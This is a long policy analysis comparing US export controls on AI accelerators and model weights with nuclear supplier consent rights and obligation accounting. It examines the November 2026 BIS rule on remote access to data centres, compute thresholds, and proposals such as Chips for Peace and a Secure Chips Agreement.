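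*Blocking statutes* are laws that forbid companies to obey foreign rules. The European Union has had one since 1996, but it covers only listed US laws, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, and not the EAR. China's broader 2021 rules let the commerce ministry prohibit compliance with foreign measures it considers unjustified, and let Chinese companies sue those who comply anyway. A Malaysian cloud company with assets in China might therefore face a lawsuit there for cutting off a Chinese customer to comply with a US rule, even if Malaysia, the host state, had no objection to the rule.

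International law also forbids a government from enforcing its rules on another country's territory without that country's permission. US officials can fine a company or refuse it future exports, but they need the host government's cooperation to enter a data center there. The third premise is therefore true in the sense that US law continues to apply in US courts, but that law does not let the United States override a host government that resists.

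In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security partly acknowledges this dependence. It undertakes to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists possible responses, such as import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export-control system. These measures would press governments for cooperation they have not promised. The pressure may well work, since a country that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has much more to lose than the European governments of 1982 did. But if Malaysia complies for that reason, its compliance would be evidence of US bargaining power and would not answer the legal objection.

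### The nuclear bargain and Article IV

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the wider bargain behind the 123 agreements. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognizes the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep the treaty's promises on weapons. It also commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information. All parties promise in Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

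Iran and many developing countries read Article IV as protecting the whole fuel cycle, including reprocessing and enrichment. The United States answers that the article mentions neither process and creates no specific right to either. This dispute matters less for consent rights than it may seem, because even if a country has a right to reprocess, it can agree not to reprocess a particular supplier's fuel, and Article IV does not oblige the United States to sell fuel without conditions. Recipients can still object that the right has little practical value if every major supplier insists on similar conditions.

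The treaty helps the supplier too. A recipient has already renounced nuclear weapons, so a consent right over plutonium helps enforce a promise the recipient has made to the whole world. If suppliers become too restrictive, the recipient can cite the treaty's promise of exchange and complain at its regular review conferences.

Computing has no counterpart to either side of this bargain. No treaty promises countries access to accelerators, and Malaysia has never agreed to stop Chinese companies from training AI models on its territory. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, but it is not binding and entitles nobody to chips. According to JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, it encourages countries to protect human rights and personal data and to monitor AI risks. When the United States restricts what a Malaysian data center may do, it is enforcing its own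 policy toward China.

### Proposals for an agreed footing

Some writers have proposed basing chip controls on agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, suggests an arrangement with three commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through subsidized access to models, local computing capacity or cash. Members would also coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the first two commitments.

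Benefit-sharing would serve roughly the same purpose as Article IV. In the interview *Cullen O'Keefe on “Chips for Peace”* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe said that expecting the United States to impose its will without offering an incentive was potentially unrealistic and immoral. He did not know what the benefits should look like, and wanted the countries receiving them to lead the decision.

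*Chips for Peace* proposes a central organization that would issue common standards, which each member would write into its own law. Experts and fellow members would check compliance, and a government that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software. The proposal includes no consent right in the nuclear sense. After delivery, the host state would regulate the chips under rules it had helped to negotiate. O'Keefe mentions, more speculatively, that mechanisms built into exported chips could block some risky uses. He also wants procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", which would presumably include sudden changes to US export rules.

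O'Keefe acknowledges several difficulties. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them sacrifices more benefits. Governments may not regulate their own military AI as strictly as they regulate companies. And a country could accept chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, then leave the arrangement and keep them. Nuclear suppliers face the same danger, though their agreements at least include a right of return.

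The JOLT Digest comment, by a Harvard law student, supports the proposal but asks what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology with countries that might give nothing back or even use it against American interests. It also warns that excluded countries could develop their own chips and form a rival coalition. That risk applies at least as much to the existing controls, which already exclude China from the best chips and give other countries little say. The question of what the United States would gain is harder to answer because nobody has specified the benefits. O'Keefe's best reply is that broad cooperation would make the safety rules work better, but this benefits the United States only if it wants those rules.

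*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, made public in 2025) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless it is under IAEA safeguards. Article III does not give suppliers a right to approve reprocessing. The United States obtained that right separately, through its 123 agreements, so a chip agreement that copied only the treaty would give exporters no equivalent right.

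Belfield does include controls over use. Members would have to prevent excessively risky training runs, which is a ban rather than a consent right. In a later phase, they would require special hardware on new chips. One version would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving signed digital certificates from an outside party. Another would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had approved it cryptographically, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. The second version would amount to a consent right over each such run, and the veto holders could enforce it without a court.

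Belfield expects countries to join because they need a steady supply of new chips. Chips become outdated within a few years or even months, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. The chip supply chain is also very concentrated. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas he reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use nuclear good that supplier governments control.

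Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and AI methods that need less computing power. It could also seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would divide countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, and he thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. He answers the objection that it would antagonize China by arguing that existing controls cut China off completely, while his agreement would offer a way back in. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the United States now considers some H200 sales to China case by case.

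Both proposals borrow from the multilateral part of the nuclear system. A treaty between the United States and a single host state would be closer to a 123 agreement. Malaysia, for instance, could guarantee that nobody on its territory would re-export US-controlled accelerators or rent large numbers of them to companies from named countries without US approval. Malaysian law would then bind second-hand buyers, and Malaysian officials could enforce the terms. In exchange, Malaysia would probably want an assured supply of chips and a promise that the United States would not add new conditions on three days' notice.

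China would not be a party to such a treaty, so a Chinese company could look for a host country that had not signed one. The United States would need similar treaties with many governments or would have to rely on its regulations elsewhere. US law also gives officials little reason to start negotiating. Section 123 requires an agreement before reactors and their fuel can be exported, whereas the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS license a shipment of accelerators to Malaysia without any promise from the Malaysian government.

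## How a claim follows the supplied item and its products

Officials need a way to tell which goods a claim covers, whether the claim rests on an agreement or a regulation. They can't do this by inspecting uranium, because processing plants mix material from many suppliers. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium and has it converted in Canada, enriched in France and reprocessed in Britain. Once that uranium has been mixed with uranium from other mines, no test can pick out the Australian atoms.

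Suppliers therefore attach their claims to quantities of material. *Obligated material* is nuclear material that its holder records as subject to a particular supplier state's conditions. A kilogram of uranium can be obligated to Australia even if none of its atoms came from there.

### Dividing a mixed batch

Australia's claim follows its uranium through two accounting conventions, both defined in the Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality*. Under *equivalence*, when Australian uranium can no longer be distinguished from other material in a plant, the operator designates an equivalent quantity of the product as Australian. The operator may not substitute a different category of material, such as natural uranium for enriched. Under *proportionality*, if Australian uranium makes up a given share of a batch entering a reactor, the same share of the material that comes out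 counts as Australian. Australian officials compare the system to a bank, whose depositors expect their balance back but not the same notes and coins.

In the United States, a government database called the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System keeps these records. According to *Obligations Accounting* (Hembree, 2016), uranium obligated to Australia carries code 31, to Canada 32, to Euratom 33, and to all three at once 88. Facilities also report changes inside a reactor, such as the loss of uranium-235 through fission and the production of plutonium.

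Suppose a foreign fuel factory blends 600 kilograms of US-supplied uranium with 400 kilograms of the same enrichment from a supplier that attached no conditions. A utility uses the blend in a reactor that its own country designed and built. With the typical composition of spent fuel, the accountants would record roughly the following:

| Material | Total (kg) | US-obligated (kg) | Other (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
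| Uranium in fresh fuel | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Uranium in spent fuel | 950 | 570 | 380 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 40 | none recorded | none recorded |

The 6 kilograms of US-obligated plutonium are spread through all the rods, because each rod contains some of the blend. The utility therefore cannot reprocess this fuel without reprocessing US-obligated material, which requires US approval.

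Section 123 also covers material used in a supplied reactor or produced through its use. If the reactor came from the United States, all 10 kilograms of plutonium would therefore be US-obligated, and so would the uranium from the other supplier. This would be true even if the utility had bought no American fuel.

A notice in the Federal Register (2025) concerns a case where the US claim came with the fuel rather than the reactor. Australia planned to send 186 spent fuel assemblies from its OPAL research reactor to the French reprocessing plant at La Hague. An Argentine company built OPAL, but the notice lists the 425 kilograms of uranium in the assemblies and the 4 kilograms of plutonium that had formed in them as US-obligated.

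### Several claims on the same kilogram

Proportional shares apply when suppliers each provided part of a batch. Several states can also have claims on the same kilogram, because each stage of processing may add one. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit of how US agencies track these obligations, gives the example of uranium mined in Australia. The uranium may acquire a Canadian obligation at a conversion plant that uses Canadian technology, then a Euratom obligation during enrichment and a Japanese one at the fuel factory. It may be obligated to all four when it reaches an American reactor.

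Suppose a Japanese utility buys 1,000 kilograms of fuel enriched in the United States, half of it from Australian ore and half from Canadian. The United States has a claim on the whole batch because it exported the fuel, while Australia and Canada each have a claim on half. If 10 kilograms of plutonium form in the reactor, all 10 are obligated to the United States, 5 to Australia and 5 to Canada, so the overlapping claims total 20 kilograms. If all three agreements require consent to reprocessing, any one of the three countries can block it.

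These claims are at least compatible with one another. Each supplier forbids certain acts without its approval, so a utility that leaves its spent fuel in the pool meets every supplier's terms.

Foreign suppliers also have claims on uranium inside the United States, and these claims interfere with the American weapons program. The Department of Energy needs low-enriched uranium to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. It cannot use foreign-obligated uranium, because the United States has promised to use that only for peaceful purposes. According to GAO, the department's only supplier of unobligated uranium stopped enriching in 2013. The only enrichment plant then left in the country, in New Mexico, belonged to the European consortium Urenco. Uranium enriched there is foreign-obligated because the technology is foreign. The United States has thus accepted, in signed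 agreements, that technology alone can give a supplier a claim.

### Exchanging obligations

Because the claims apply to quantities of uranium, two plants can trade them without moving any material. One plant might hold 25 grams of Australian-obligated uranium that a customer wants free of foreign claims, while another has 25 grams of the same type with no obligation. Both plants report the exchange to the database, and the Australian obligation moves to the second plant.

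GAO counted 817 such exchanges in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015, 802 of them by commercial companies. About 92 percent of the obligations exchanged were to Australia or Canada, and 3 percent were to several countries at once. The companies wanted to avoid the cost and danger of transport and to give customers uranium with the obligations named in their contracts. Some customers preferred unobligated uranium because it made bookkeeping easier. One company told GAO that it "could not operate" without exchanges.

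Suppliers limit what holders may exchange. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* explains that the two quantities of material must belong to the same category and contain the same amount of uranium-235. An exchange must not reduce the quality or quantity of material under Australian safeguards, and an exchange between jurisdictions needs Australian consent case by case. US rules set similar limits. According to a document published by the NRC, a company would need the government's approval each time it wanted to move obligations from uranium enriched below 5 percent to uranium enriched above 5 percent.

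In 1988 the magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German company Nukem had used exchanges to get around Australia's controls, which required Australian consent for enrichment above 20 percent. John Kerin, the responsible Australian minister, replied that the companies had broken no conditions. After an exchange inside Euratom, the uranium enriched above 20 percent was under US safeguards, and an equivalent quantity elsewhere remained under Australian safeguards. The environmental group Friends of the Earth Sydney argued that actual Australian atoms could still reach the French and British weapons programs. The Parliament of Australia concluded that it would take much more evidence to show that equivalence was a loophole into military use.

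Kerin's reply addresses the worry about quantities, but it also shows how an exchange can weaken a consent right. Australia still had a claim on as much uranium as before, but it no longer had a say over the batch to be enriched, which the consent requirement was meant to give it. A holder with plenty of unobligated material of the right category could in principle make a similar exchange before reprocessing, if its agreements allowed it. A country has less room to do this when more of its stock is obligated to strict suppliers.

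This works only if the records are accurate, and sometimes they weren't. Some American plants had traded away more material of a given kind than they held, leaving what the auditors called negative obligation balances. According to GAO's follow-up notes to the audit, the Department of Energy introduced a report in 2017 to catch such cases. The NRC later warned that the database could not close a plant's accounts while its foreign obligations were out of balance.

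### What Washington knew about its material abroad

The United States has kept much weaker records of its own material in other countries. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) found that US agencies had no comprehensive, current inventory of this material by country, facility and quantity. The US database recorded exports accurately, but its managers warned against using it to estimate what partners still held, because nobody systematically reported what happened to the material after export.

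In 1992 Congress gave officials 90 days to report where the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported was. Of an estimated 17,500 kilograms still abroad, they could verify the location of 1,160, or about 7 percent. The rest was not necessarily missing. US estimates matched the partners' figures in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in another 8 the partner did not reply in time. The officials promised to reconcile the differences, but auditors found no sign that they produced a further report.

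Most of the agreements let the United States request inventories, so the gap arose largely because it did not ask. In 2011 it was comparing records annually with only five partners, and only one of them gave details for each facility. The report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which then had 27 member countries, was a single page. A 1995 government assessment had projected that Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium over the next 10 to 20 years. The auditors concluded that the United States could not identify which European countries or facilities held such material.

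IAEA inspectors could not fill the gap, because they do not record which supplier has a claim on the material they check, and they keep what they learn about each country confidential.

The agencies mostly disagreed with the auditors' recommendations, objecting in part that the agreements are reciprocal. If the United States asked Australia to report by facility, Australia would have to list a few sites, while the United States would have to report on hundreds that held Australian uranium. That burden is real, but Australia showed that an exporter could at least do better than the United States did. It reconciled its records with every partner each year and told its parliament where its material was. Its safeguards office, ASNO, still publishes figures for each stage of the fuel cycle. In 2023, for example, 1,662 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium went to the United States for conversion,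 and 166 tonnes went to reactors in Ukraine. Even so, US reports to Australia give national totals and do not name facilities.

Some of this has changed. GAO notes that the Department of Energy completed a first inventory of US-origin highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013. A later GAO report says the agencies at first called a similar inventory of plutonium "impractical and unwarranted". By June 2017, however, the department had begun one and expected it to take years. GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented, which seems premature because the work had only started. As of September 2016, there was still no central record of US material overseas and no new reporting by facility.

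A consent right can work despite poor records if the partner is honest. Japan had to tell the United States about its 126 fuel assemblies in 1978 because it wanted permission to move them. But without an inventory, the United States would have trouble noticing if a partner reprocessed US-obligated fuel without asking.

### Which states could claim a chip

An AI chip is much easier to identify than nuclear material because it has its own serial number and remains a separate object in the data center. Regulators therefore don't need rules on equivalence or proportional shares, but they still have to find out where the chip is.

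The US claim also survives when a manufacturer builds the chip into something larger. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 controls on data centers apply to covered US-origin items even when they are part of a foreign-made product or mixed with one. Companies cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content. A Malaysian server containing American chips is thus a little like the blended fuel, although the chips can still be counted.

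The computing those chips perform is harder to assign. Suppose a data center has 6,000 Nvidia accelerators and 4,000 from Huawei. The operator could promise that its Chinese customers use only the Huawei chips and everyone else uses the Nvidia ones. If this separation existed only on paper, it would resemble an exchange of obligations. A nuclear supplier may accept such an exchange because the atoms are identical, but a chip regulator would have little reason to, since the operator's logs can record which chips ran each job.

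Deciding who may claim the chip is more difficult. Besides the American design, a typical Nvidia accelerator contains a processor made in Taiwan with Dutch lithography machines, and stacks of high-speed memory that usually come from South Korea. Nuclear practice offers a precedent for each of these states:

- Taiwan could claim the chip as its exporter, as the United States claims fuel that leaves its territory. This is arguably a more direct link than the American one.
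- The Netherlands could argue from technology, as with the uranium from New Mexico. ASML's machines help make nearly every advanced chip, so this claim would reach about as far as the US foreign direct product rule.
- South Korea could point to the memory, without which the accelerator is useless. Its claim would resemble that of a supplier whose uranium went into a blend, though the memory remains a distinct part.

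If all four states required consent, the Malaysian company in the Johor example would need four approvals to rent to its Shanghai customer. A utility with fuel from several suppliers is in much the same position, but no agreement gives four states a say over a data center in Johor.

China could make a strong claim to Huawei's accelerators, because Huawei designs them in China and the Chinese company SMIC makes many of them there. If a Malaysian data center bought some, Beijing could require the operator to get its approval before renting them to an American defense contractor. The United States would find it awkward to object on principle, because its own claim to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan is less connected to territory. The United States also recognizes Chinese claims on uranium. China has its own code, 35, in the US database, and American plants have exchanged Chinese obligations.

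The United States could claim the same Huawei chips, because SMIC has relied on American equipment. BIS cited this reason in May 2025 when it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators risked violating US export controls. Beijing and Washington might both demand a say over the same chip in Malaysia. The operator could satisfy both by turning customers away, as a utility can by leaving its spent fuel in the storage pool. But this stops working if either government forbids companies to obey the other, as China's 2021 rules on foreign measures allow Beijing to do.

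### From plutonium to model weights

The US claim to plutonium made in supplied fuel or reactors rests on the words "produced through the use of", which appear throughout the Atomic Energy Act's conditions. Kerr and Nikitin show that these words apply to "special nuclear material", which means mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The claim therefore covers only the product that could go into a bomb, and not electricity, which is a reactor's main product.

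For an AI data center, the nearest equivalent of plutonium is the file of weights that training produces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, placed certain weights under export control for the first time, in a new classification, 4E091. Sending these weights abroad would need a license, but letting a foreign customer use the model over a network would not, a distinction much like the one between plutonium and electricity.

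The control applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations). The hypothetical data center in Johor has 10,000 accelerators. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, the center would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model on additional data, but excluded data collection and preparation.

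BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for what a model could do, and said it might replace the measure if a better one appeared. The rule also had large exceptions. It did not cover weights that the developer had published, or published weights that someone else had trained further by a limited amount. It also did not cover an unpublished model that was less capable than the best published one, because anyone who wanted a dangerous model could download the better one. As published models improved, the control would therefore have covered fewer unpublished ones.

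The legal argument for controlling weights produced abroad began with the accelerators, which were already subject to US rules. The new provision treated a data center as a plant and its chips as "major components" of that plant. If a foreign data center with such chips produced weights above the threshold, the weights were also subject to US rules, wherever they went. This is close to the nuclear principle, with the data center in place of the supplied reactor.

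BIS would have presumed denial of licenses for most destinations, with much easier terms for close US allies. It justified this strictness on the grounds that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model could do, and that the weights were easy to copy and send on. Nobody had to apply, because the Trump administration never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed 4E091 from the control list.

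### A model trained 60 percent on US chips

Suppose a developer in Malaysia uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train an unpublished model more capable than any published one. Nvidia chips perform 60 percent of the operations and Huawei chips perform the other 40 percent. For simplicity, this example excludes the possible US claim on the Huawei chips.

Nuclear accountants would attribute 60 percent of the product to the United States. This makes sense for plutonium, because 6 kilograms out of 10 are useful, and dangerous, on their own. But a claim on model weights has to cover the whole model or none of it, because each step of training adjusts numbers that all the earlier steps have already shaped. No part of the file is the American part, and 60 percent of the file would be useless.

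Under the 2025 rule, the United States would have claimed the whole model, because the model was above the threshold and the Nvidia chips were a major component of the plant that produced it. If China had adopted the same rule for Huawei chips, it could have claimed the whole model too. Both claims would then have applied at once, like those of several suppliers on the same kilogram of uranium, and either government could have refused to let the weights leave Malaysia.

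In a smaller run, the US claim could depend on the order in which the chips were used. A developer training a model with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations might use Nvidia chips for the first 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, stopping below the threshold, and then cross it on Huawei chips. US officials could say that American chips had produced most of the model, and the developer could answer that those chips had never produced a controlled model. The rule was clear, however, that once a model had crossed the threshold on US chips, more training on other chips would not free it from the US claim.

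A more serious weakness of the analogy is that people can copy model weights. Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium that goes to France is no longer in Japan, so a theft leaves a shortage that inspectors may find. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and an inventory would show nothing missing. A right of return would also mean little, since a government could hand back the file and keep a copy.

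Developers can also alter weights, such as by fine-tuning them or storing each number with fewer digits to save memory. The 2025 rule covered these altered versions, but an inspector would still have had to recognize one, and an altered file no longer matches the original number for number. Plutonium also changes form, from metal to powder to fuel pellets, but it remains plutonium, which laboratories can measure.

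After training, the weights can be used without the chips that produced them. The developer could run the model on Huawei chips in another country, where a US claim on the Nvidia chips in Malaysia would not help. Separated plutonium can likewise be used without the reactor it came from, which is why suppliers want a right of consent before anyone separates it.

A developer could also have ended the US claim by publishing the weights. DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of its leading models. A utility, by contrast, cannot free plutonium from the obligations attached to it by offering it to everyone. BIS exempted published weights partly because published models are valuable to small companies and safety researchers. With that exemption, the control would have stopped a company from sending a model to one foreign partner but not from releasing it to the whole world.

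In the Johor example, the Shanghai company trains its model and copies the weights to China. With 4E091 gone, the United States no longer has a classification aimed at that copy. If it wants a say over the model, it has to act while the company is still renting the chips.

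## Which uses of an exported chip need approval

Under a 123 agreement, a country needs US approval to retransfer supplied material or to reprocess it. Sending exported chips on to another country closely resembles retransfer. Reprocessing is harder to match to a use of chips, because a country does it at home with material it already has. An inspector can tell a reprocessing plant from a cooling pool, but a data center looks much the same regardless of who is using it or what they are computing.

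### Reexports and in-country transfers

A *reexport* is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian company in the Johor example sold its accelerators to a data center in Shanghai, it would need a US license, just as TEPCO needed approval to send its spent fuel to Britain. The main difference is that every retransfer of US-obligated nuclear material needs consent of some kind, while a reexport needs a license only for certain destinations, buyers and uses. The Malaysian company could generally sell the same accelerators to a French bank without a license.

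The EAR also cover a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, known as an *in-country transfer*. Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur buys 1,000 accelerators to detect fraud. If it sells them to another company in Malaysia, the end user changes. If it keeps them but starts using them to design missiles, the end use changes, even though the chips haven't moved. BIS can require a license for either change.

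Nuclear agreements cover something similar to a change of user, since they forbid transfers to "unauthorized persons" even inside one country. A change of use is closer to reprocessing, because it could give the United States a say over what a holder does with an item that stays in place. This is not yet a consent right, because BIS still has to specify which uses need approval. For many years, BIS did not treat the most common way of sharing an accelerator as a transfer.

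### Why renting long needed no license

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It reasoned similarly about software. BIS saw no export if a company let foreigners use a program on a US server but not download it, and they received no code, license key or controlled technology.

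Export rules cover goods, software and technology, and a cloud tenant receives no chip. On this view, the data center was the only relevant user of the chips, and the tenant was buying a service. That distinction was reasonable when most tenants wanted storage or web hosting, but it became much harder to defend once a tenant could rent 10,000 accelerators and leave with a finished AI model. The Shanghai company in the Johor example would have needed a license to buy the accelerators, even for use in Malaysia, but not to rent them for a year.

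In May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal under the older rules. But the EAR did not generally forbid renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia.

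In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that controls on physical exports did not cover it. By November 2026, the House had passed the bill, and senators had proposed other measures, including congressional review of licenses for chip sales to China and a requirement that the Commerce Department track AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought new legislation was unnecessary. Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026), which reposted a Forbes report, quotes him as saying, "We have all the rules we need, we just need them enforced."

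### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new control on data centers, section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced accelerators, and certain computers that contain them, to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country on the US arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5. The list has more than 20 countries, including China (which includes Hong Kong for this purpose), Iran and North Korea.

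The location of the data center matters much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the control covers data centers "wherever located", so it applies in Johor or Frankfurt. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries. A data center in Texas appears to fall outside the control, because installing a chip in the United States is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

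The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who will rent the chips.

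A separate provision covers chips that have already arrived. Suppose the Johor data center received its accelerators in 2025 for Malaysian customers and starts renting them to the Shanghai company in 2027. BIS treats this as a new transfer, and the owner or operator of the data center, or any other party making the transfer, must get a license. This part of the rule is the closest to a nuclear consent right, because an act in the host state triggers the need for approval long after the sale.

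Data centers already providing such service before the rule came out had to obtain a license by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19) or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese retailer can rent any number of accelerators in Malaysia to recommend shoes, but it needs approval to train a large language model on the same machines. To apply the exemption, the data center's operator has to know what its tenant is doing as well as who the tenant is. Checking compliance will depend partly on technical means of observing what the tenant is doing.

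The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. For some chips, this is more lenient than the policy on shipments to China, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for certain chips, such as the H200. So a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips may face a more lenient review if it rents them in Malaysia than if it tries to import them.

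Several other parts of the rule apply before a data center has any customers:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
- Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from that requirement, a form of advance consent, if the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that the reports are monthly.
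- Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are AI accelerators. The rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license, or has its ultimate parent there. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own accelerators made abroad.

The exemption for American companies does not cover their customers. An American cloud company would not need a license under the five-country requirement to bring new accelerators into Johor, but it would still need one under section 744.24 to rent large numbers of them to the Shanghai company.

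BIS also threatened trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion. It may temporarily ban exports to the foreign companies and people involved, or add them to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign parties.

### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips involved. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. If the result differs between number lengths, the highest one counts. TPP excludes the doubling in speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

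An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a customer reaches the threshold with its 759th H100. The same calculation for other Nvidia chips gives:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
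| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

The 10,000 accelerators in Johor, if they are H100s, have a combined TPP of about 158 million, or 13 times the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the rule doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. Suppose a Chinese company rents 758 H100s, one fewer than the limit. If each sustains 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier example, they will perform just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year and take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

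However, 10<sup>25</sup> operations is still a lot. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 that calculates at the same speed but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The 758 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months, without anyone asking for US approval. But a company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would need a license, although it would use only 240,000 hours of chip time. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so a limit fixed in TPP will allow better models each year unless BIS lowers it.

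A customer might also divide its work among several data centers, each below the threshold. BIS anticipated this by counting *linked data centers* together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company training one model across three sites would have to connect them closely, so they would probably count as linked. It could more easily run copies of a finished model at separate sites, because the copies don't need to communicate. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs more effectively than large services.

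### Three difficult tenants

A data center may need a license because a customer's ownership has changed, even if the customer's use of the chips has not. For example, a start-up in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, and a company headquartered in Hangzhou buys the start-up halfway through the lease. The start-up keeps the same staff and runs the same programs, but the data center now needs a license because it is serving a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The 90-day period would not help, because it applies only to data centers that were already serving such companies when the rule was published. Once the operator knows of the takeover, it has to suspend the service or apply for a license. A careful operator would make every lease require the customer to report changes of ownership.

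If the parent company genuinely moved its headquarters from Hangzhou to Singapore, the lease would no longer need approval under this part of the rule, even if the people and the model stayed the same. A Chinese investor's 40 percent stake is harder to classify, because the operator has to look into it even though the license requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

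Suppose a Malaysian broker rents 3,000 H100s and sublets 500 each to six customers, two of them Chinese. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so renting through a broker does not exempt the Chinese customers. Each uses about 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they use about 16 million. Whether the control applies depends on whether BIS adds the two together, and BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster identifies how to aggregate computing power as one of the main issues on which companies should comment.

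The data center also has to find out that the Chinese customers exist, which can be a problem in practice. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. A nuclear supplier has less need to trace such a chain of separate companies, because the host government's promise covers everyone in the country.

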